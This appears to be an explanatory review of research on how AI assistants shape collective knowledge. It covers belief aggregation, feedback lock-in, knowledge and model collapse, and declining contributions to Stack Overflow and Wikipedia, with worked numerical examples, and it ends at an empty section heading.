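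### How beliefs spread without AI

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of how people learn from one another. Each person starts with an estimate of some quantity, then repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of their own estimate and their contacts' estimates:

p_i(t+1) = Σ_j T_ij p_j(t)

Here p_i(t) is person i's belief in round t, and T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone's belief can reach everyone else through some chain of contacts, the beliefs normally converge on a consensus.

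People who learn this way are naive, because they count the same information again each time it comes back to them. Real people may do something similar. Choi, Gale and Kariv found that people in three-person networks updated fairly well in some circumstances, but had trouble with repeated observations and with second-hand information of uncertain origin.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when naive learning still leads a large crowd to the truth. The consensus is a weighted average of everyone's starting beliefs, and each person's weight is their *influence*. People have more influence if others trust them, especially if those others are influential too. When starting beliefs are independent and correct on average, the consensus approaches the truth as the crowd grows if and only if the influence of the most influential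 person shrinks towards zero.

Suppose everyone in a city, including a popular columnist, gives half their weight to the columnist's opinion. The columnist's starting belief then makes up half of the final consensus, however many people live there, so the crowd can't average away the columnist's mistakes. Golub and Jackson show that a small group's mistakes also persist when the group has a fixed share of everyone's attention.

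### Adding an AI to the network

An assistant could receive as much attention as the columnist, but it also learns from the people it advises. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such an AI to DeGroot's model. It has no information of its own. In each round, it blends its previous output with a weighted average of people's current beliefs:

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ_i α_i p_i(t)

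People, in turn, blend what they hear from their contacts with the AI's output:

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) Σ_j T_ij p_j(t) + β_i a(t)

The *training weight* α_i is person i's share of the AI's training data, and β_i is how much that person relies on the AI. The updating parameter ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1, and a low value means fast updating because the AI keeps little of its old output.

Each person receives one piece of evidence at the start, and all the evidence is equally good, so the group's best estimate is the simple average of the starting beliefs. The *learning gap* is the distance between that average and the consensus the group reaches. A group with no gap has used its information well, but it can still be wrong if the information was poor.

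### A case with two people

Suppose person 1 gives their own belief a weight of 0.8 and person 2's a weight of 0.2. Person 2 gives their own belief 0.6 and person 1's 0.4. They start with beliefs of 0 and 1 respectively, so pooling their information evenly would give 0.5.

Without AI, person 1 has two-thirds of the influence, because person 2 defers to person 1 more than person 1 defers to person 2. The consensus is 1/3, and the learning gap is 0.167.

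The example now adds an AI with equal training weights, a reliance of 0.5 for both people, and ρ = 0.5. In round 1, the two people hear only each other, and the AI's first output is the average of their starting beliefs. The two equations apply from then on.

| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No output yet |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
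| Long run | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

In round 2, for example, person 1 would have moved to 0.28 if they had listened only to person 2. Averaging that with the AI's output of 0.50 gives 0.39. The AI reduces the learning gap to 0.0625 because it gives person 2 more weight than person 1 does.

If 90% of the training weight is on person 1, perhaps because person 1 posts far more online, the AI's first output is 0.10. The consensus falls to 0.1875 and the gap grows to 0.3125, nearly twice what it was without AI.

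The formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive gives a consensus of 0.75 − 0.625w, where w is the training weight on person 1. A weight of 40% would close the gap. This is below 50% because it has to offset the excess influence person 1 already has. The AI helps if the weight is between about 13% and 67%, and does harm outside that range.

### When the AI updates too quickly

To choose the right training weight, a developer would have to know who listens to whom and how much each person relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any single weight would reduce the learning gap under a wide range of conditions. They divide the population into a majority and a minority, each talking mostly among themselves, and vary how segregated the groups are and how much each relies on the AI.

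Their main theorem shows that when updating is fast, with ρ below some threshold, practically no training weight helps under all the conditions, but that a range of weights does once ρ is above the threshold.

Their formula can show why. Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority, people are 50 times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group, and the AI weights the groups by size. The majority starts at 1 and the minority at 0, so the best possible consensus is 0.67. Without AI, the consensus is 0.80 and the gap is 0.129. With AI, the gap is:

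| Reliance on the AI (majority, minority) | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.291 | 0.097 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.223 | 0.104 |

When the majority relies heavily on a fast-updating AI and the minority hardly uses it, the majority's beliefs follow the AI while the minority's barely move. The AI keeps retraining on the minority's beliefs, and the consensus falls to 0.38. When the minority relies on the AI instead, the consensus rises to 0.89. Who uses the AI matters less when it updates slowly, because it keeps more of its first output, which came from people's independent starting beliefs.

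Slow updating doesn't fix badly chosen data, however. In the two-person case with 90% of the weight on person 1, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 widens the gap from 0.31 to 0.37, because the AI retains more of its biased first output. Updating at ρ = 0.9 also isn't slow enough for every pattern of use. If the majority's reliance were 0.99 and the minority's 0.01, the gap would be 0.23.

The theorem also sets a demanding standard, because a training weight fails if it makes things worse under any of the conditions, including those where nearly everyone in one group relies on the AI and hardly anyone in the other does. A fast-updating AI can still be very helpful when both groups use it about equally, as the first row of the table shows.

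### Whose beliefs the AI learns from

When both groups rely on the AI equally, giving the majority's data too much weight in training always does harm. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the limit is 80% of the training weight. Above that limit, the gap grows as the groups become more segregated.

The effect of giving extra weight to the minority is less predictable. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, when reliance on the AI is low, it helps only at moderate levels of segregation. If the groups mix freely, the minority doesn't need the extra weight, and the consensus moves too far towards the minority's views. If they hardly mix, the majority has too little contact with the minority to balance the AI's slant.

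They favour *local aggregators* instead, each of which learns about one topic from people with direct knowledge of it. Suppose hospital staff know about waiting times and factory workers know about local jobs. One aggregator learns about waiting times only from the staff, and another about jobs only from the workers. If each group also relies on its own aggregator more than the other group does, the learning gap is smaller for both topics than it would be without any aggregator.

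Replacing the two AIs with a single global one worsens beliefs about at least one topic. Giving hospital staff more weight in training improves beliefs about waiting times but worsens beliefs about jobs.

Much of this result follows from the set-up. The local aggregators learn only from people with relevant knowledge, whereas the global AI must use the same training weights for every topic. When training a single assistant, a real company could give more weight to medical journals on health and to local newspapers on jobs. That assistant would behave more like a set of local aggregators.

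The model's most important assumption is that nobody receives evidence after the start. People can't read a new study, check the finished bypass's accounts or discover that a prediction failed, and the AI can't consult documents, so nothing corrects an early distortion. The model therefore applies best to questions where little new evidence arrives between one version of an assistant and the next.

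### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that feedback between people and AI could make a population so confident in a false belief that new evidence can't easily change it. In their mathematical model, everyone takes a new measurement of some quantity in every round. Users report their beliefs to the AI, which combines them and sends back the result.

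Users mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs. They therefore count their evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns this inflated confidence and passes it back to users, who count it as evidence again.

Each trip around this loop multiplies the confidence from earlier rounds by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ (lambda) is how far the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how far each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means taking the other side's confidence at face value. If the product is 1 or less, beliefs converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the false confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so new measurements soon make almost no difference.

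With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but it depends on the AI adding up the confidence of all its users. If the AI averaged their confidence instead, each user would have a weight of 1/100 and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to be more confident in the AI's answer than the AI's stated confidence justified. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

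They also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents playing people with opinions on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that they believed was an expert, but it only summarised their own views. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range. But the agents were told to trust the authority and received no outside evidence, so the simulation shows how lock-in might happen but doesn't measure how likely it is among people.

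Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They then checked whether the trend turned downwards when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On their main measure, it did at all three replacements they could study, but some other measures gave mixed results. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

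This is weak evidence for a feedback loop. People might have asked different questions because the new version had different abilities, and a request to a chatbot doesn't necessarily reveal what the user believes. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred.

Small experiments with people have had mixed results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work by Glickman and Sharot in which interacting with AI amplified small biases in people's judgment. It also cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues on revising stories, in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups of people and AIs kept a better balance between diversity and creativity.

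If double counting is the problem, an AI that tracks where its information came from should be less vulnerable. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested models trained to give less weight to repeated reports from the same source. In each of three simulated rounds, the models received one AI-derived report and up to three human repetitions of it, none containing new evidence. The training reduced errors from this feedback by 65% to 77% on average for one family of models and by 79% to 91% for another. Online posts seldom come with such a clear record of their sources, so real training data would be harder to handle.

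### Knowledge from the middle of the range

A population can also lose knowledge without coming to believe anything false. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) models people who neglect unusual ideas because common ones have become easier to learn. *Knowledge collapse* is a lasting loss of shared knowledge. Peterson uses the term for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, while other researchers use it for a shrinking stock of general knowledge.

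The simulation has 25 people. In each round, a person can study a subject the traditional way, use a cheaper AI version or do nothing. Traditional study produces a random sample from the whole range of knowledge, which Peterson represents as a bell-shaped curve. The AI version produces samples only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge.

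Peterson measures how far public knowledge is from the true curve on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if the AI version costs as much as traditional study, 0.22 if it is 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it is half the price. (The paper describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but the printed distances make it about 4.4 times.)

The damage keeps getting worse only if new generations of people or AI systems take public knowledge to be the whole range. They then look for new ideas only within that range, and the AI's middle section narrows too. Without this turnover, public knowledge loses some of its edges and then stays stable.

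People can also correct the problem. As unusual knowledge becomes scarce, it becomes more rewarding to find, so people who notice this quickly will pay for traditional study even when AI is much cheaper. The result also depends on how narrow the AI is, and the effect is minimal if the AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the mean. Models' claims became more varied between 2022 and 2025, which is a reason to expect less damage than the default settings predict. However, the bell curve is only a metaphor, and nobody knows which cut-off matches a real assistant.

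In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people receive no new evidence after the start. In Qiu and colleagues' model, they receive it in every round without giving anything up. In Peterson's simulation, it is always available, but people get it only if they decide it is worth what they must give up.

### Model collapse

Peterson's work responded to earlier research on what happens to the AI systems themselves. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) described *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the original data. Rare content disappears first. For example, a word that makes up one in 10,000 words of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000 words. If the word is absent and the next model learns only from that sample, the model can't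 recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. In an example that Peterson reprints, the ninth-generation model was given a passage about medieval church towers and listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. But when they included a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training, performance declined only slightly.

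Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested a more realistic case in which developers keep their old data. They trained language models on short children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the original stories and everything generated since. With image models, errors still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from generated faces.

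In a simplified mathematical version, replacing the old data with each new batch adds the same amount of error in every generation, so the total error grows without limit. If each new batch is added to the old data instead, the newest batch in generation n is 1/n of the total and adds error in proportion to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays below a fixed limit.

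The amount of new human writing also matters. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained 12 generations of a very simple model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The model predicts each word from the two before it. Le measured how many rare words from the first training text survived and how much *perplexity* grew. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

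| Training text for each new generation | Rare words kept | Growth in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

But old knowledge can cause errors when the world changes. Le also trained language models on the home cities of 2,000 fictional people, with 30% fresh text in each generation. When each model continued from its predecessor and nobody moved, the models gave the right city for 65% of people. When 40% of people moved between generations, the models were right for only 28% and gave an outdated city for another 21%. Models trained entirely on fresh text were right for about 53% and gave outdated cities for at most 3%.

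Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think that many warnings about model collapse exaggerate the danger. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and two research teams had drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which errors doubled and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because errors had risen, and the other said the models had avoided collapse because errors had stopped rising. The most alarming predictions usually assume that developers delete all their old data, which they have no reason to do. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare content a real threat.

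Keeping old human writing in the training data therefore makes it unlikely that future AI models will break down completely. It does less to prevent the distortions that Acemoglu and Qiu model, where the training data come from people whose beliefs have already changed. Most datasets would count articles based on a chatbot's answers as fresh human text. The supply of independent writing also depends on whether people still have reason to find things out for themselves.

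### One model or several

Several different AI systems might preserve knowledge that a single one would lose. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models. They divided the same Wikipedia text among the models in each group. In each later round, they pooled the group's output, shuffled it and divided it among the models as new training data.

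The single model predicted real text best at first, because it learned from all the original data, but it got worse quickly. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four did best. The group of 16 started badly, because each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but improved over time. With larger models, the group of 16 did best over ten rounds.

Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round narrowed the differences between the groups, but the best number of models still increased with the number of rounds. In practice, developers keep far more human writing than that, so the advantage of several models might be smaller or take longer to appear.

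Variety may not be the only reason the larger groups did better. Each of their models also trained on less AI-generated text, so that text did less damage once its quality had fallen. Hodel and West think both factors contributed. They argue that exchanging output helps because a model can still learn from text that contains nothing new for the model that wrote it.

Commercial assistants may offer less of this benefit than you would expect from their number. Hodel and West gave each model a separate portion of the text, but competing companies train their models on much of the same web, and those models often make the same mistakes. The experiment measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia's wording, so it can't show whether people who used the models would hold truer beliefs.

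## How accurate assistants can reduce the supply of public knowledge

A programmer who tracks down a rare software bug benefits mainly from having a working program. Some programmers then explain the bug and its fix on a public forum, where the post can help thousands of other people and become training data for later AI models. If an assistant fixes the bug in a minute, the programmer saves an afternoon but has nothing to explain and never writes the post.

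Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when a whole community behaves like this. The assistant in their model has no bias, and people give its advice exactly the weight it deserves. More accurate advice can still leave them worse informed in the long run, because they stop producing knowledge that others need. In the extreme case, which they call *knowledge collapse*, the community's general knowledge shrinks to nothing. (Peterson used the same term for a narrowing of its range.)

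### Two kinds of knowledge from the same effort

The model distinguishes *general knowledge*, such as how diseases work, from *context-specific knowledge*, such as one patient's symptoms. Good decisions require both. A doctor who knows a patient's symptoms exactly but not their cause can't choose a treatment, so the model gives context-specific knowledge no value by itself.

The same effort produces both knowledge of a particular case and general knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns a lot about the patient and a little about medicine. The knowledge about the patient is useful immediately, while the medical lesson mostly benefits other doctors. One doctor's contribution to general knowledge is too small to give that doctor a reason to work harder.

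Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. A precision of 1 means a typical error of 1 unit, and a precision of 4 means a typical error of half a unit. The precision of the public stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + C(t)) + Σ²

C(t) is the precision that everyone's effort adds. Σ² is the variance added by changes in the world, such as new diseases or financial products, which make old knowledge less useful.

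Suppose X is 4, Σ² is 0.05 and people's effort adds 1. The precision rises to 5, so the variance is 0.20. Changes in the world then raise the variance to 0.25, which returns the precision to 4, so this effort is just enough to maintain the stock. If everyone stopped contributing, the precision would fall to 2 after five periods and to 1 after fifteen.

### Why good advice reduces effort

A person's context-specific precision, y, is the sum of what they knew at the start, what their own effort adds and what the AI's advice adds. Their judgment counts as right if it is within 1 unit of the truth. The chance of this is G(y) = 2Φ(√y) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The marginal value of precision, or how fast that chance rises as y increases, is

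g(y) = φ(√y)/√y

where φ is the standard normal density. At y = 1 this is 0.242/1 = 0.242. At y = 4 it is 0.054/2 = 0.027. Advice that raises a person's precision from 1 to 4 therefore raises their chance of being right from 68% to 95%, but cuts the return to further effort about ninefold.

People choose the effort, e, at which a little more would cost as much as it gained:

e^(α − 1) = Δ × λ × G(X) × g(y)

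The left side is the burden of a little more effort, and α, which is always above 1, sets how steeply that burden rises with effort. On the right, Δ is the extra value of combining the two kinds of knowledge, and λ is the context-specific precision that a unit of effort adds. AI advice substitutes for effort because it lowers g(y). Public knowledge complements effort because it raises G(X), the chance of being right about the general question, and learning the details of your own case is more worthwhile when you know enough to interpret them.

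The table shows the community's long-run outcomes in an illustrative case. People start with a context-specific precision of 1. If everyone puts in one unit of effort, each person's own precision rises by 1 and the public stock rises by 10. Effort e lowers a person's utility by e²/2, and Σ² is 0.1. A decision yields a utility of 1 if both judgments are right and 0 otherwise.

| Precision of the AI's advice | Effort | Right about the general question | Right about their own case | Average payoff after the cost of effort |
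|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.189 | 94% | 72% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 89% | 85% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 82% | 92% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 75% | 96% | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 37% | Over 99% | 0.37 |

People are best off when the advice has a precision of about 1.5. Beyond that, they gain little from knowing their own case better but lose a lot of general knowledge. However, they aren't worse off than with no AI until the precision reaches nearly 4.

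The harm also takes time to appear. When advice with a precision of 3 first arrives, the public stock is still intact, and the average payoff rises from 0.66 to 0.90. The payoff then falls to 0.71 as the stock runs down. An experiment that compared people with and without the assistant on its first day would correctly find a large benefit but miss the later loss.

### The tipping point

In the table, general knowledge declines gradually as advice improves. A sudden collapse requires people to be much more sensitive to the reward for effort. The *elasticity* of effort, 1/(α − 1), is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The table uses an elasticity of 1. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a trap exists only if the elasticity is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third.

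The number 4 comes from how the public stock behaves when it is nearly empty. Changes in the world then destroy an amount of precision proportional to X², so if the stock halves, maintaining it takes a quarter of the effort. But the reward for effort also falls, in proportion to √X. With an elasticity of 2, halving the stock halves people's effort, which is more than enough to maintain what remains. With an elasticity of 6, halving the stock cuts their effort to an eighth, which is less than the quarter needed, so the stock keeps shrinking.

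When the elasticity is above 4 and the advice isn't too accurate, the community has two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. A community that starts above a certain threshold moves towards the high level, and one that starts below it loses all its general knowledge. More accurate advice raises the threshold and lowers the high level until they meet. Past that point, the only stable outcome is no general knowledge, so a small improvement in the AI's accuracy can cause a large loss of knowledge.

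Pooling knowledge more widely helps because each person's effort then informs more people. But the accuracy a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its size. For very large communities at risk of a trap, the best level of accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse, so a regulator aiming for the best level would have little room for error.

### The proposal to limit precision

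Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who adds random noise to the AI's advice. Noise with the same variance as the advice's error would halve the advice's precision, for example from 3 to 1.5. In the table's case, that would raise the long-run payoff from 0.71 to 0.76.

The paper proposes a two-phase policy for communities at risk of collapse. The regulator blocks AI advice completely until people have rebuilt the public stock of knowledge, then allows it up to the best level of precision. The MIT Stone Center's summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes this as a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap, and says both phases are generally necessary. According to the paper, however, a community with enough general knowledge can skip the moratorium. One with too little can't recover even under a moratorium, because it would be below the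 threshold for recovery without any AI.

The policy is optimal only by a standard that ignores temporary losses. Acemoglu and colleagues judge it by average welfare over an infinite future, so losses during the moratorium don't affect the result, however long it lasts. In practice, patients and investors would go without good advice during that time.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no company has a reason to make its own product worse, and that countries competing over AI are unlikely to agree on a cap. They think limits within particular professions are more realistic. They also prefer better pooling of what people learn, another remedy that the model supports. Better pooling always raises welfare in the basic model and doesn't require anyone to give bad advice.

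### What happened to Stack Overflow

The clearest evidence of people contributing less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) covers the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000, but they had already been declining for years.

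To isolate ChatGPT's effect, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four forums that it was likely to affect less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then. Relative to these forums, posting on Stack Overflow was down by about 25% after six months and by 15% on average over the period. The true effect was probably larger, since some people on the other forums used ChatGPT too.

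Posting fell among both beginners and experts, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so ChatGPT was replacing more than bad questions. *Beyond Code* (2025), a paper on software development, reports a related finding by Burtch and colleagues that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on the discussion site Reddit. This suggests that people asked fewer technical questions in public but did not abandon online communities.

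The decline since then has been far steeper. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The number of questions fell by 39% in the six years before ChatGPT and by 92% in the next three. Unfriendly moderation had driven some people away, but that problem began years before 2022. The later figures have no comparison group, and one would be hard to find now that AI is good at mathematics and many more people use it.

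*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the volume of questions about 30 programming languages with projections from earlier trends. After three years, the volume was about 80% below trend. This method can't separate the effect of AI from other changes since 2022, but the pattern fits AI well, because languages with more existing questions, and so more training data, generally had larger declines.

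Easy questions declined more than advanced ones. A model that Han and colleagues had checked against human ratings classed 15% of Python questions as advanced at the start and 54% at the end. They conclude that complex knowledge persists, but their figures suggest that the number of advanced questions fell too. For every 100 questions expected under the old trend, 15 of them advanced, the site received about 20, 11 of them advanced. This estimate is rough because it applies Python's shares to the total for all 30 languages.

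A question that is never posted isn't always a loss of knowledge, since many easy questions already had answers in the archive, which people can still read. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis. AI companies may be able to learn from those chats, but other programmers can't search them, so the move is still a loss in a model of public knowledge.

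### Fewer readers on Wikipedia, but perhaps as many editors

Wikipedia has lost readers, and AI is responsible for at least some of the loss. Google put AI summaries above its search results in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this delay to estimate the summaries' effect. They compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. Search traffic to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to either comparison group. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger.

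The total decline in Wikipedia's traffic is harder to explain. According to the Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier, and blamed AI. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper about Wikipedia, cites an outside estimate that visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. Its writer doubts that AI is the main cause and thinks younger people have turned from reading articles to scrolling through fragments of content.

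Readers matter to the supply of knowledge because some of them become editors. The Wikimedia Foundation warns in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. So far, there is little evidence of an effect on editing:

- Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of popular, recently created articles. They then compared articles that closely resembled the AI version with those that didn't. After ChatGPT's release, the similar articles lost readers relative to the others. They also lost edits, but that difference was not statistically significant. Much of the gap arose because activity on the dissimilar articles increased.
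- *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared activity before and after the release in twelve languages and found no evidence of an effect on edits or the number of editors.
- Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, show that editing of English Wikipedia peaked around 2007, long before ChatGPT. They found no lasting change in how much editors discuss and govern the site. But they used article editing as the baseline for comparison, so they can't tell whether AI affected the articles themselves.

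Acemoglu and colleagues cite the study by Lyu and colleagues, which two of them co-wrote, as evidence that people are reading and writing fewer articles. The study supports only the decline in reading with any confidence. Editors may respond more slowly than readers. They may also have different motives, since many enjoy the work or the community, and an assistant that answers questions doesn't replace either. Edit counts could also become less informative as AI does more of the writing. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that a growing share of the text in new Wikipedia articles is AI-generated.

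### People who would keep learning anyway

Everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities contain older experts whose main work is to preserve knowledge and pass it on. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in every human society studied have helped provide for children after their own childbearing years. These experts don't learn in order to solve their own immediate problems, so AI advice wouldn't take away their reason to make an effort. Robbins argues that even a few of them would rule out the outcome in which there is no general knowledge.

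That is correct, but a few experts might preserve very little public knowledge. In the table's case, effort without AI adds about 1.9 to the public stock each period. If dedicated experts supplied 0.1 of that 1.9 regardless of the AI, people would be right about general questions at least 67% of the time, compared with 37% in the table's last row. If the experts supplied 0.5, about a quarter of the 1.9, people would be right at least 84% of the time. The long-run payoff would then approach 0.84 as advice improved, and capping the AI's accuracy would gain almost nothing.

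The objection therefore depends on how much of a field's knowledge comes from such people, and on who replaces them. Han and colleagues worry that the easy problems through which beginners enter a field are disappearing. Since experts start as beginners, the supply of experts could eventually shrink too if people skip this stage.

Kallel and El Louadi criticise both the model and popular summaries of it. The theorem does not show that AI is mathematically certain to destroy human knowledge or that more accurate AI is always worse, though popular summaries claimed both. Modest accuracy helps, and the trap requires an elasticity that nobody has measured. That elasticity probably varies widely. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, so they would keep learning where a hobbyist might stop. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they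 find. Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model fixes its two kinds of knowledge in advance, so it can't count new skills that people develop by working with AI. They note that earlier alarms, such as Socrates's warning that writing would weaken memory, proved exaggerated, but they accept that AI may be different.

In the original model, extremely accurate advice eventually drives welfare to zero at any elasticity of effort, although the decline isn't sudden when elasticity is low. They therefore go a little too far in suggesting that the best accuracy in that case is close to the highest that technology allows. The elasticity in the table is just 1, and welfare in the last row is still lower than with no AI. The community would avoid this outcome if it had a source of general knowledge that advice can't displace.

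Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the elasticity by following teams or companies that adopt AI at different times and recording how much each publishes before and after. Researchers would also need to track private documents to distinguish people who stopped explaining things from people who now explain them privately.

### General knowledge that AI produces

AI itself could be such a source. The baseline model assumes that only people produce general knowledge, and this is no longer true. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The proofs show that no method using a manageable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square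 grid of numbers. Both have versions that a computer can check line by line. Anyone can now use this result, which didn't depend on a person solving their own immediate problem.

Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated this possibility in an extension of the model, where AI adds its own discoveries, which they call *synthetic data*, to the public stock. They expect this to work best where software can check the results, such as in formal proofs. The arithmetic is the same as for Robbins's experts. General knowledge can no longer fall to zero, and it increases with the amount that AI discovers. But for any given amount of discovery, more accurate personal advice still reduces general knowledge, because people make less effort.

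The extension keeps the amount of AI discovery fixed while the advice improves. In practice, discovery and advice are likely to improve together, since a model that can prove new theorems can probably also give better advice. Kallel and El Louadi therefore add a term for AI's contribution, which grows with the AI's accuracy. If that contribution grows fast enough, the public stock of knowledge rises even as people's effort falls.

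AI may also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a programmer's rough notes into clear documentation. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in another extension, where better AI also pools human knowledge more effectively. General knowledge still eventually disappears at the table's cost of effort unless each extra unit of precision multiplies the capacity for pooling by at least about 1.65.

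In mathematics, AI may well add more public knowledge than it displaces. The case is weaker for questions such as how a town's new bypass has affected its shops, because no proof checker can confirm an answer and someone has to go and look. The supply of knowledge about these questions still depends on people having a reason to find out.

Every version of the model also assumes that people absorb public knowledge without effort, so whatever enters the record immediately improves everyone's judgment. Recent experience at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, gives reason to doubt this. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's committee warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for previous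 editions.

A computer-checked proof gives mathematicians good reason to believe a theorem, which is a gain on Goldman's measure of true belief. But in the model, general knowledge is valuable because people use it to make sense of their own problems, which usually requires understanding it. The number of proved theorems could grow quickly while the number of people who can explain them stays the same or falls. STOC now requires each paper to have a video in which an author explains the work.

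## How to measure the effect on a whole population

To measure an AI assistant's effect on a population, researchers have to find out what a sample of the whole population believes and estimate what the same people would have believed without the assistant. Scoring the assistant's answers or surveying only its users would miss its effects on everyone else. For example, if the assistant leads programmers to stop posting their fixes online, some people who have never used it lose out too.

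*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares short AI experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. It distinguishes *personal exposure*, the direct use of AI, from *ambient exposure*, which reaches people through institutions and other people. For example, a voter who has never used a chatbot may still hear a chatbot's answer from a neighbour.

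### Choosing questions that will have answers

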